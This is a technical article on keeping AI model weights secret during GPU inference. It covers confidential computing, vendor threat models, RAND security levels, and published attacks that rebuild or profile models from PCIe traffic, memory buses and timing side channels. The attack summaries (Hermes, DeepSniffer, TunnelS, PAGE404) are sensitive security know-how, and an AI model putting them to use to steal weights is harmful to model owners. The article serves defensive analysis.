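# Protecting AI model weights while they are in use on GPUs

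## Why a model is exposed while it runs

A neural network consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them, called weights, which training adjusts until the network produces useful output. The weights fill a file of tens or hundreds of gigabytes, and anyone with a copy of that file and a fairly standard program for running it has the model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on disguising weights in GPU memory, points out that training takes months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing, while a thief can use the resulting model at almost no further cost. Protecting weights in use means keeping them secret while a machine is computing with them, even from people who own the machine, administer it or can open its case.

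Inference means running a trained model on new input. A language model takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the model passes a list of intermediate values, called activations, through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies the list by large tables of weights. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition, which suits GPUs, chips that do thousands of such operations in parallel. The GPU sits in a server, called the host, which has its own CPU, operating system and administrators. The host usually also has a hypervisor, which is software that divides one machine among several virtual ones.

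Weights in training change constantly and, as Jain and colleagues observe, tend to stay in a few tightly managed clusters. Once a model is in service, its weights are fixed, and its developer copies them to many machines, often rented ones in other companies' buildings, where they stay loaded for long periods.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation industry body, sets out the usual terms for this problem in its white paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Data is at rest when it is in storage, in transit when it is crossing a network, and in use when a processor is working on it. Data at rest and data in transit are routinely encrypted.

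Encrypting weights in storage or in transit is routine because a disk or cable only has to deliver the bits it received. Nothing in between has to compute with the weights, so they can be encrypted beforehand and decrypted afterwards.

A GPU can't do useful arithmetic on weights encrypted with a standard cipher such as AES. Suppose a weight is 3 and an activation is 5, so their product should be 15. AES might turn the 3 into 212 under one key and into 9 under another. Multiplying either number by 5 and decrypting the product gives noise instead of 15, because multiplication needs a usable relation between the plaintext and the ciphertext, and a good cipher destroys every such relation. Ordinary software therefore decrypts data first and computes on it "in clear text", as Attoresi puts it in *Confidential computing*, an explainer for the European Data Protection Supervisor. Nertney (2023)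 writes in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an NVIDIA white paper, that until recently the industry could secure data in motion and at rest, but data in use remained at risk.

### From the disk to the arithmetic units

A model's owner might encrypt its file well, then run the model on a GPU in a server with no special protection. The file on disk is ciphertext, so a thief who steals the drive can't use it unless the drive also holds the key.

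To start the service, a program on the host reads the file and decrypts it into the CPU's main memory. The weights first become readable there, and the decryption key is in the same memory while the program works. The operating system and the hypervisor can read that memory, so anyone who controls either can copy the model. Someone with physical access to the machine could also intercept the weights, because main memory normally sits on separate modules connected to the CPU by wiring on the circuit board.

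Next the weights cross PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and a GPU, again as plaintext. This normally happens once, when the service starts, and can take little more than a second for a 70 GB model.

The weights end up in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted in the same package as the GPU die. They stay there in readable form for as long as the service runs. Programs on the GPU read them on every pass but never change them, so HBM works as a stable read-only store of the model, according to Jain and colleagues. Common serving software also lays the weights out in large unbroken blocks, in a predictable order, which makes a raw copy of the memory much easier to interpret. NVIDIA leaves HBM unencrypted even in the confidential mode of its H100, a widely used data-centre GPU.

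From HBM the weights move in small pieces onto the die. They pass through the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares, then through smaller memories close to the arithmetic units, and finally into the registers that feed the multiplications. They are in plaintext throughout. NVIDIA's introduction to confidential computing on the H100 describes the compute engines as running "plaintext code on plaintext data", which applies even with the security features switched on. The main protection at this last stage is that the circuits are tiny and hard to reach. To read a register directly, an attacker has to observe signals inside a working chip.

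A model too big for one GPU is split over several, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link between GPUs, or over a network if the GPUs sit in different servers. Without further measures, these links also carry plaintext. During inference most of this traffic is activations, but Jain and colleagues note that the networks between racks also carry pieces of models.

### Reading 70 GB for every token

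How often the weights travel is easiest to see with numbers. Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token, with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) stored at one byte each. That is 70 GB, which fits into the 80 GB of memory on a single H100 with 10 GB to spare. For a model on one GPU with short inputs, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token as

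time per token = max( p × N / B , 2 × N × b / C )

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, N the number of parameters, B the bandwidth of HBM, b the number of requests that the GPU handles together, and C the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. The first term is the time for reading the weights and the second the time for the arithmetic. The two overlap, so the slower one sets the pace.

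For a single user, reading the weights from memory takes far longer than the arithmetic. NVIDIA lists the memory bandwidth of the H100 SXM, the larger version of the chip, as 3.35 TB/s, so reading 70 GB takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's peak rate. Caching does not help much, because the H100's L2 cache holds only 50 MB, about 1/1,400 of this model, and no longer contains the first layers by the time the GPU finishes the last. The GPU has to read all the weights again for the next token, so the whole model crosses the interface between HBM and the die about 48 times a second.

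A lightly used server and a busy one read weights from memory at about the same rate, as long as somebody is generating text. This is because a GPU that handles requests in a batch applies each weight it reads to all of them. By Erdil's formula, the time per token stays at 21 milliseconds until the batch reaches roughly 300 requests, though on this card the 10 GB of spare memory, which has to hold the stored context of every conversation, would probably run out well before that. Mixture-of-experts models read less each time because they use only some of their weights for any one token, but a varied stream of requests will eventually use all of them.

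An attacker has more chances to copy a model from HBM traffic than from PCIe traffic. A listener on PCIe has to be in place when the model loads, and may get only one chance. At the memory interface, a complete copy passes every 21 milliseconds, so the listener can capture on a later pass whatever it missed. A device that captured a different thousandth of the model on each pass would have all of it in 21 seconds. The traffic is frequent and repetitive enough that it presents no obstacle itself, but attaching such a device to wires inside a sealed chip package is hard.

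The same figure sets the speed that encryption has to match. The table gives the time that 70 GB needs at four different rates.

| Where the data passes | Rate in one direction | Time for 70 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption by the CPU, at the 2023 launch of the H100's confidential mode | about 4 GB/s | 17.5 s |
| PCIe, fifth generation | 63 GB/s | 1.1 s |
| NVLink on an H100 | 450 GB/s | 0.16 s |
| HBM on an H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 0.021 s |

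NVIDIA measured the first rate. The PCIe and NVLink rates come from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026); NVIDIA's specification lists 128 and 900 GB/s because it adds the two directions together. The 17.5 seconds is acceptable for loading, which happens once. If every read from HBM ran at the same rate, each token would take 17.5 seconds, more than 800 times as long as on the unprotected GPU. AES works on 16-byte blocks, so a cipher between HBM and the die would have to process some 210 billion blocks a second on each GPU without delaying the arithmetic. Jain and colleagues attribute the absence of such a cipher to this overhead, which they call prohibitive, but they infer this from the design of GPUs and do not measure it.

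### Computing without decrypting

Some forms of encryption do preserve arithmetic. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the key holder can decrypt. If it were fast, nobody would need to trust the server. The fastest published systems can now run real but small language models. A system by You et al. processed an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B, a model of 8 billion parameters, in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and in 25.3 seconds on eight. By Erdil's formula, the same pass without encryption could take as little as 5 milliseconds on one H100, so the slowdown is up to about twenty thousandfold. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds to generate each output token with the same model on a GPU, so an answer of 500 tokens would take almost fourteen hours.

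These speeds are improving quickly. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 366.4 seconds for a 128-token prompt on one H100, only two months before the 94.5-second result. A bigger problem than speed for an owner of weights is that these systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights in plaintext on the server. Fan and colleagues state explicitly that they do not protect the weights. Encrypting the weights as well would mean multiplying two encrypted values instead of a plaintext weight and an encrypted activation, which takes substantially more computation, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). Somebody with the key would also still have to decrypt every answer.

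Secure multiparty computation is another approach, and a good deal faster. It splits each secret number into random-looking shares that add up to the original, and gives each share to a different server. The servers compute on their shares and exchange masked values, and none of them sees the secret. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran LLaMA-7B on two servers with one GPU each, and took 5.6 seconds for an input of 16 tokens and 8.9 seconds for 64. An older system took about five minutes per token on a model of that size, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026). Each FuseFSS run used up between 69 and 134 GB of key material that cannot be reused, and the security holds only if the two servers do not collude and no intruder gets into both, because the shares together reveal the secret. FuseFSS treats the weights as public by default. It can also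 work with secret-shared weights, so it could in principle hide a model from each server's operator, but the owner would need two truly independent operators and would have to accept waiting seconds where a GPU needs milliseconds. Neither technique can yet replace hardware protection for a 70-billion-parameter model with paying users.

### Hardware that keeps the host out

The practical alternative is to compute on plaintext inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE by three assurances: outsiders cannot view the data in it, alter that data, or alter the code that runs there. Outsiders include the operating system, the hypervisor, the administrators and the owner of the machine. Because the arithmetic runs on plaintext at full speed, the overhead is much lower than with cryptographic methods. *Trusted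 Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks with less than 7% overhead, and Jain and colleagues cite 10 to 20%.

A TEE is of little use to a remote owner who cannot tell whether it is switched on. Attestation lets the owner check this through a signed report in which the hardware proves its identity and lists the firmware and settings it is running. The owner's software first sends a fresh random challenge, which the hardware signs along with the report so that nobody can pass off an old one. If the signature is genuine and the contents match what the owner expects, the owner releases the key that decrypts the weights. Otherwise, the weights stay encrypted. The owner no longer has to trust whoever runs the host but must still trust the chip's manufacturer, which Attoresi identifies as the original source of trust in the arrangement.

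## Deciding which attackers to defend against

Trusting a TEE's manufacturer also means accepting its threat model, a list of the attackers the TEE is meant to withstand and what each of them can do. The manufacturer doesn't promise protection against anyone else. The owner of the weights needs their own threat model before choosing hardware, because a GPU in confidential mode may be enough to protect the weights from a curious administrator but not from someone who can take the server apart.

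The table sorts attackers by what their access lets them do. Root access means full control of the host's software. Reading a bus means recording the signals on the wiring between chips. An interposer is a device that sits in the path of those signals and can also alter them, but installing one usually requires switching the server off and unplugging a part. Opening a chip package means removing the casing around the silicon, which requires a laboratory.

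| Attacker | Root on the host | Read a bus | Insert an interposer | Open a chip package | Do the vendors promise protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Only by breaking out of a virtual machine | No | No | No | Yes, apart from side channels |
| Host administrator | Yes | Not physically | No | No | Yes, apart from side channels |
| Technician with minutes at the rack | Sometimes | Briefly | Yes, if the server can go down unnoticed | No | On PCIe, but not on CPU memory |
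| Cloud operator with unlimited access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with outside help | On PCIe, but not on CPU memory |
| State with a chip laboratory | Yes, by intrusion or through the operator | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the risk of destroying the chip | No |

Another tenant is the easiest of these attackers to defend against. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100's confidential mode, reviews published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs that exploit shared caches or flaws in how one GPU is divided among users. These attacks typically require the attacker and victim to share a GPU, so renting whole GPUs removes most of the risk.

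An administrator can do much more. Gu and colleagues assume an administrator who can replace the GPU's firmware, move the GPU from one virtual machine to another, or reach it through the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. An administrator can also see what crosses PCIe without a probe, because the traffic passes through a staging buffer in memory that the host can read. Confidential mode protects this traffic by putting only ciphertext in the buffer. According to Nertney, the H100 also blocks the management controller's access to tenant data, leaving it with basic information about the card's health.

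A technician has little time with a server, but a few minutes may be enough to plant a device and collect it on the next visit. A cloud operator can take a server out of service for a week and claim it is under maintenance.

### What the vendors promise

In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney sets three goals for the H100's confidential mode. Two are to prevent the host from reading or altering what the virtual machine holds. The third is to protect against "basic physical attacks", and NVIDIA states that interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR (the CPU's main memory) "cannot leak data or code". "Sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service are out of scope. The white paper does not define the difference between basic and sophisticated attacks, but Gu and colleagues count opening the package to probe HBM or the chip's internal wiring as sophisticated.

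NVIDIA can keep this promise by itself on PCIe, since its own engines encrypt what enters and leaves the GPU, but not for DDR memory. Nertney later explains that data in the virtual machine sits in host memory, secured "with facilities provided by the CPU vendors". The promise about DDR interposers therefore depends on the protections Intel and AMD offer, and both companies exclude such attacks. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer to recover secrets from encrypted DDR5 memory. Intel responded in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP.

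The security guarantees for the complete server are therefore weaker than the GPU document suggests. This matters because the weights pass through the confidential virtual machine before they reach the GPU, and that machine also holds the keys for the encrypted link. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the virtual machine undermines the protection of the GPU as well. An attacker who can read the virtual machine's memory does not need to break the encryption on PCIe.

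The industry has no settled definition of a "basic" physical attack. *Confidential Computing* (2025), a survey by Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, reports that the Confidential Computing Consortium counts bus monitoring as basic and therefore in scope, along with reading memory modules after a shutdown and plugging a hostile device into an existing port. But Intel, a prominent vendor of the technology, puts memory interposers out of scope. A buyer who reads "protects against basic physical attacks" should ask the vendor which buses are covered.

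Bertani and colleagues also list side-channel attacks, which need no physical access, as out of scope for the CPU technologies of Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM. For example, an administrator with root can interrupt an AMD confidential virtual machine after every instruction and watch how it uses the caches. Such leaks endanger short secrets such as keys more than 70 GB of weights, but a thief may need only a key.

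NVIDIA's 2023 paper also described more protection for NVLink than some of the company's later products provided. In it, Nertney names both NVLink and PCIe as links an attacker might tap, and describes encryption on every path into and out of the GPU. The paper accompanied an early-access release, and NVIDIA warned that early software might not support everything the paper claimed. NVIDIA later listed NVLink encryption as removed from Protected PCIe, the mode that joins several Hopper GPUs, "to improve performance". It restored the encryption in Blackwell, and describes confidential mode on the HGX B200 and B300 as covering up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption.

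The best evidence suggests that NVIDIA's threat model for its newer chips has the same exclusions for physical attacks as before. The August 2025 edition of NVIDIA's white paper covers both Hopper and Blackwell, and keeps the 2023 headings on altered payloads, replayed messages and side channels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), drafted for a non-profit that works with AI labs and data-centre operators, the SL5 Task Force, cites that edition for its statement that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protected models and nearly the speed of unencrypted operation across a whole rack. Those claims don't establish whether the protection covers interposers, so a buyer of Rubin systems should get the exclusions in writing.

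### Levels of security for model weights

A threat model should cover an attacker's money, skill and patience as well as their position. The usual scale for these resources comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by the size of operation they can mount, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes those below it.

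| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation | What RAND asks for while weights are in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Nothing specific |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encryption whenever weights travel over public networks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Interfaces that make copying hard, even for authorised staff |
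| SL4 | Routine operations of leading state groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that never release the weights |

RAND first calls for confidential computing at SL4, with several conditions. The TEE must generate and keep the key that encrypts the weights. It may run only signed code that has been specified and audited beforehand, and that code may output only the model's response. The TEE must also resist physical attack, which RAND says current GPU versions do not, citing NVIDIA's 2023 paper. That is harsher than the paper itself, which includes basic physical attacks in its scope. But RAND's summary is closer to the protection a buyer gets from a whole server, because the CPU vendors exclude some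 physical attacks. Turning on confidential mode in an ordinary server therefore does not meet RAND's requirement for SL4.

The experts behind these levels agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though they thought it was not ready for production in mid-2024. They agreed much less about defending against states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are best read as informed estimates, and RAND presents them as a guide for calibration, not a standard.

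For SL5, RAND proposes keeping weights that are in use inside sealed devices modelled on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that banks and certificate authorities use to store their most sensitive keys. The device would accept requests for inference and limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would be unable to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI. It specifies the enclosure as "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels, so the requirement cannot be met as written.

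Thiergart and colleagues have since turned SL5 into draft requirements, published as version 0.1 in March 2026. Under these requirements, an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) must protect the model even if an attacker controls the host, taps the links or attacks the hardware itself. The accelerator, not the host or its CPU, must control which memory the host can access. It must encrypt all traffic to other accelerators and have tamper protection wherever data is in plaintext, including the compute cores and memory. It must also run only signed code and guard against a host that combines individually harmless operations to leak the weights.

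No commercial GPU meets this list. According to the draft standard, memory isolation and code verification on Blackwell still depend on the CPU's TEE. The draft also has a narrower purpose than RAND's levels, because its network has no connection to the outside world. That suits a lab using a model for its own research but rules out selling access over the internet. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but lists the availability of suitable accelerators by then as an open question.

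Two other recent schemes have similar names but different uses. The levels in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) grade how far an organisation has adopted confidential computing, starting with isolation from the host, rather than which attackers it can stop. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier framework to research know-how, which can leak in a short conversation even if the GPU is secure.

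### Renting GPUs from a cloud

A standard product is enough for a developer who serves a model on eight rented GPUs and is worried about other tenants and the provider's administrators. The developer needs to rent whole GPUs in confidential mode, on servers whose CPUs support TDX, SEV-SNP or Arm's equivalent, since even a new GPU can't provide the mode in an older server. The developer also needs a key server outside the provider's control, or the administrators could fetch the key. Anthropic, in a white paper on "confidential inference" systems, uses that term for protecting users' data, the model or both, so a developer considering a ready-made service needs to check that it protects the weights and not only users' prompts.

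If the developer also worries about the provider's technicians, NVLink needs protection too, which favours Blackwell servers over Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode. The CPU's memory bus is also exposed, but switching from Intel to AMD does not help, because both companies exclude attacks on it from their threat models. The remaining option is to pay for physical separation. RAND considers a cloud insufficient for SL4 unless the customer's hardware has at least a separate room. It suspects that standard cloud services cannot reach SL4, though a "boutique" one might.

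A separate room guarded by the provider's own staff stops an unauthorized technician but not the provider itself. The developer would still have to trust the provider, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary. If the operator has unlimited access, the developer has to post its own staff, accept the risk, or leave the cloud. Location also matters. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services use state power against companies operating there.

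### Running GPUs in one's own building

A developer with its own data centre has no other tenants and controls who can enter, so the likely thief is an employee or an outsider who has recruited one. RAND's experts estimated that a criminal syndicate would have a 60 to 80% chance of using bribery to get useful help with a theft from an average technology company with basic security. They put the chance above 80% for a top-priority state operation. Getting an agent hired is harder for the syndicate, which they gave at most a 20% chance, but the state's chance was again above 80%.

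Most of the defenses RAND recommends against insiders belong to SL3 and need no special GPU. Staff work with the weights through interfaces that don't let them simply copy the files, two people approve every change to sensitive code, and no more than 20 people can make copies. One option lets researchers run any code they like on a server whose output is capped, for example at 400 KB an hour. At that rate, copying out a 1 TB model would take about 285 years. The 70 GB model from the previous section would take 20 years, or 10 if compressed to half its size. Even without compression, 5% of the file could be copied out each year, well over the 1% ceiling RAND suggests, so a smaller model needs a tighter cap.

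Confidential mode prevents the host's administrators from copying the weights, but not the engineers who write the inference program. Their code runs inside the TEE, handles the weights in plaintext and could send them out. Whoever decides which code may receive the key has the same opportunity. This is why RAND insists on audited, signed code. A company that buys the GPUs without setting up independent review and signing is still exposed to insiders on its software team.

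An insider who can open a server can also reach the memory bus. The company can protect against this with guards, locks and tamper detection, without depending on a landlord to provide them. At SL4, RAND wants no one person or pair to be able to reach the machines without further approval. If the insider might be working for a state with a chip laboratory, the company also has to make sure that no GPU leaves the building with weights still in its memory. Thiergart and colleagues advise approaching vendors about protection inside the chip while the vendors are still designing the accelerator, since such features take years to develop.

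## Finding what unencrypted buses reveal about a model

An insider who can open a server can steal data from the GPU without opening the GPU itself. PCIe traffic in an ordinary server is unencrypted, so a recorder on the link can copy everything the CPU and GPU send each other without altering it. The recording may contain three things of very different value.

The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, their types and sizes, and how they connect. It fits on a few pages, and developers of open models publish it. The weights are the 70 GB of numbers that those layers use, and a thief who has both the architecture and the weights can run the model. The third thing is a record of the model's inputs and the outputs it gave for them. A thief can use this record to train an imitation, which researchers call a substitute model, without having the weights. Training the imitation takes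 computing power, and it only approximates the original.

Someone who taps the PCIe link of a busy language model can record a lot of its output. Answers cross the link as token numbers of perhaps four bytes each. A server that handles 100 requests at once, each at the 48 tokens per second worked out earlier for a 70 GB model, sends back about 415 million tokens a day, which take up less than 2 GB. A customer would have to pay for that much output, and the provider might notice. Someone tapping the link gets it without paying, along with customers' prompts.

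### Rebuilding whole models from PCIe traffic

In *Hermes Attack*, presented at USENIX Security in 2021, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) showed that a recording of PCIe traffic can be enough to copy a whole neural network, including its weights. In their scenario, a company sells its model inside a machine that the customer keeps on its own premises and pays for each year. The host and the GPU are each well protected, the host perhaps even by a TEE, but the link between them is not encrypted.

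Interpreting the recorded traffic was harder than capturing it. Processing a single image generated millions of packets. Many arrived out of order, and only 1 to 2% were useful for rebuilding the model. NVIDIA does not document the format of its GPU commands. The traffic also does not include layer types, because the CPU has already translated each layer into kernels, small programs that run on the GPU.

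The researchers first ran models they knew on the same kinds of GPU and noted which kernels each type of layer used. Most AI software takes its kernels from NVIDIA's standard libraries, so an unknown model will largely use the same ones. The researchers then recorded the bus traffic while the victim model processed one image, put the packets in order and separated the commands from the data. The commands that launch kernels revealed the layer types. These commands also contain the memory addresses that each kernel reads and writes, so the researchers could tell that two layers were connected when one read from an address the other had written to. To find a layer's weights, they took the address its kernel read from and looked for the earlier transfer that had filled it. That transfer contained the weights as ordinary numbers.

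They tried this on three image classifiers and three NVIDIA cards: the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy, original and rebuilt | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier (handwritten digits) | 8 | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5 to 11 minutes |
| VGG16 | 60 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 11 to 17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 72 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6 to 10 minutes |

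On all three cards, each rebuilt model had exactly the same accuracy as the original on 10,000 test images. The copies lacked only what is used in training but not needed to run the model, such as dropout layers, which switch off random parts of the network, and the learning rate.

These models are tiny by current standards. A language model with 70 billion parameters is more than 4,600 times the size of the largest. Zhu and colleagues' recorder could hold 4 GB for each direction, and the traffic from a 500 MB version of VGG16 already slightly exceeded that. They suggested using a 64 GB recorder or joining several partial recordings. Even 64 GB is too little for a single recording of a 70 GB model, but buying more storage would fix that. Loading may be slower than the link allows, which makes recording easier. Jain and colleagues measured a peak of 6 GB/s while a common serving program loaded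 a model over a 32 GB/s link.

It is less clear how well the rest of the method works on language models. When Jain and colleagues tested a defence against Hermes in 2026, they emulated the attack in software rather than tapping a real link, and the model they rebuilt was a small two-class image classifier. They also point out that current serving software records a sequence of kernel launches once and then replays it, which hides the order of the layers from someone watching later traffic. This makes an unknown architecture harder to recover, but it matters less for a language model that repeats one type of block dozens of times or has a design close to a published one. Even with replay, the weights still cross the bus in plaintext.

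Jain and colleagues' defence loads the layers in random order. This reduced the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 0.9 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing between two classes. But the recorded bus traffic still contains every weight, and a thief can keep it and try to work out the layer order later. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as making theft harder, not keeping the weights secret.

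### Inferring layers without reading any values

Encrypting the data would have stopped Hermes. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) studies what an attacker can learn without seeing the data. The attacker watches the bus between the GPU and its memory and sees the address and time of each access and whether it is a read or a write. On PCIe, the attacker sees when each kernel starts and finishes. The method therefore also works on encrypted data, as long as the addresses stay visible.

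Different types of layer produce different patterns of memory traffic. A ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, writes as much as it reads, while a pooling layer, which shrinks an image, writes less. But many kernels look alike, and judging each one separately got about 30% of them wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from speech recognition, where a program uses the surrounding words to identify an unclear one. Layers also tend to appear in certain orders. A convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, is often followed by normalisation or a ReLU, and seldom by a fully connected layer. The researchers generated 8,500 random networks and used 80% of them to train a sequence model on these patterns.

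The error rate is the number of layers that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the true number of layers. It was 1.7% for VGG19, 4.0% for ResNet34 and 14.4% for the much more complicated NASNet. Adding random noise of up to 30% to the measurements raised the average error rate from 8% to 16%.

The connections between layers come from the addresses. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, the preprint of the same work, explain that only activations are both written and read during inference, while weights are only read. If one layer reads an address that an earlier layer wrote, the first feeds the second. The amount of data moved then gives the approximate size of each layer's input and output. For a convolution, these sizes have to satisfy

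output height = ⌊(input height + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1

where K is the width of the filter, P the padding added around the image, S the step by which the filter moves, and the brackets mean rounding down. Several answers can fit. With an input and output height of 32 and a step of 1, the filter could be 3 wide with a padding of 1, or 5 wide with a padding of 2. The researchers simply picked at random among the combinations that fitted.

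Even though the extracted architecture was imperfect, it helped with a further attack. An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person barely notices the change. An attacker who can't see inside the victim model can build such images on a substitute and hope that they also fool the victim. Hu and colleagues attacked a ResNet18 with 1,000 images and counted a success only if the model gave the wrong answer they had chosen. Substitutes from unrelated families of networks succeeded in 14.6 to 25.5% of cases, and substitutes with the extracted architecture in 75.9%. Part of the gap came from the poor choice of family in the first group, since substitutes from the ResNet family reached 43% without any bus data. An attacker who could guess the family would gain 33 percentage points from the extraction, rather than 50 or 60.

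DeepSniffer does not recover weights. The attackers had to train their substitute models themselves, so the method helps a thief imitate a model but not copy it. The experiment also used the GPU's built-in performance counters instead of a probe, so it tests how much an attacker could learn from the signals, but not how well anyone could collect them. It ran on an NVIDIA K40, whose memory connects to the GPU over an external bus. On an H100, that bus is inside the package, where someone who can only tap the circuit board can't reach it.

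### Loading weights once or streaming them

If a model fits in GPU memory, its weights are exposed on the PCIe bus only while it is being loaded. Later traffic is mostly commands, prompts and answers, so a tap installed an hour after the service starts can record the model's behaviour but can't capture the weights until the next load.

An attacker watching an unencrypted bus may not have to wait long for the model's weights to cross it. Servers reload models after crashes and updates, and operators load them onto new machines when demand grows. A host administrator can also force a reload by restarting the machine. The weights therefore have to be protected before any of them cross the bus, and the owner should treat an unexplained restart as a possible theft attempt.

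A PCIe tap has many more chances to record weights when a model is too big for its GPU's memory. Suppose a 100 GB model runs on one 80 GB card, with 70 GB of weights in GPU memory and 30 GB in CPU memory. If the GPU does all the arithmetic, it has to fetch those 30 GB for every token. At 63 GB/s that takes nearly half a second, so the same weights cross PCIe about twice a second during text generation. The recorder can collect them piece by piece, which removes the storage problem that Zhu and colleagues had. The other 70 GB still cross only once. Some programs avoid the streaming by having the CPU compute the layers stored in its memory, so activations cross PCIe instead.

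An attacker who can do more than listen to the link doesn't have to wait for the model to be loaded. The link is mostly idle after start-up, and an attack called TunnelS uses a modified driver to read GPU memory back across it while the model keeps running. Jain and colleagues used this technique to dump the memory of an unprotected GPU, then rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours. They assumed the attacker knew the architecture and had one correct answer to check the result against. To stop this attack, the GPU itself has to reject the request, because encrypting the normal traffic would not be enough.

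### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption on PCIe hides the weights, tokens and contents of commands from a passive listener. Gu and colleagues expect it to make analysis like that of Hermes and DeepSniffer harder, though not impossible. Ciphertext is about as long as the plaintext and crosses the link at the same time and in the same order, so a 70 GB burst at start-up reveals the model's approximate size. The timing of the small messages that follow may reveal the length of each answer. NVIDIA's confidential mode also leaves some metadata in plaintext, which a later section covers.

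Another tenant can learn some of this without tapping the link. Programs that share hardware slow each other down, so one can learn about another by timing its own work. Jain and colleagues describe attacks that send traffic over PCIe and measure the delays, but they judge that these attacks reveal only coarse properties, such as the model's size or architecture. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes a similar attack on a shared GPU, in which the delays as the GPU switches between two users' programs reveal the types and order of the victim's layers.

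*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a newer channel in NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. When the GPU keeps using a page of CPU memory, the driver moves that page into GPU memory. Tenants with separate hardware partitions of the GPU still share the driver, so a spy can tell when the victim is keeping the driver busy by timing how long its own pages take to move. The spy identified which of 20 language models the victim was running with up to 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. A classifier that relied on the burst of activity while the model loads was trained on one cloud provider's machine and was still right 72% of the time on another's. For one small model, the spy could also estimate the number of tokens processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

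The spy was choosing among 20 models it had already studied, which is much easier than working out an unknown architecture. NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue because the leaked information is coarse-grained. That is reasonable for the weights, but less so for a customer who wants to hide which model they use.

Tenants who each rent a whole GPU may still share the server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a spy program on one GPU that repeatedly timed reads from its own buffer in that memory. The reads slowed down when a model on another GPU was sending data there. From the length of each slowdown, the researchers could rank the model's answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 across five models of 0.5 to 14 billion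 parameters. They could also tell whether a model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5% against 50% for guessing, provided the model's refusals were shorter than its answers.

The attack needs a steady flow of data from GPU to CPU memory, such as when a model is partly held in CPU memory. Even then, the full attack succeeded on only about two thirds of newly started victim programs. A production serving system that sent its data in bursts leaked nothing usable. Placing the two tenants on separate memory controllers almost removed the signal, so a customer can ask for a whole server, or at least a whole CPU socket with its own memory. Both teams tested ordinary processes or containers, not confidential virtual machines. But Song and colleagues' channel depends on when data moves and how many pages it touches, so encrypting the contents would not by itself close it.

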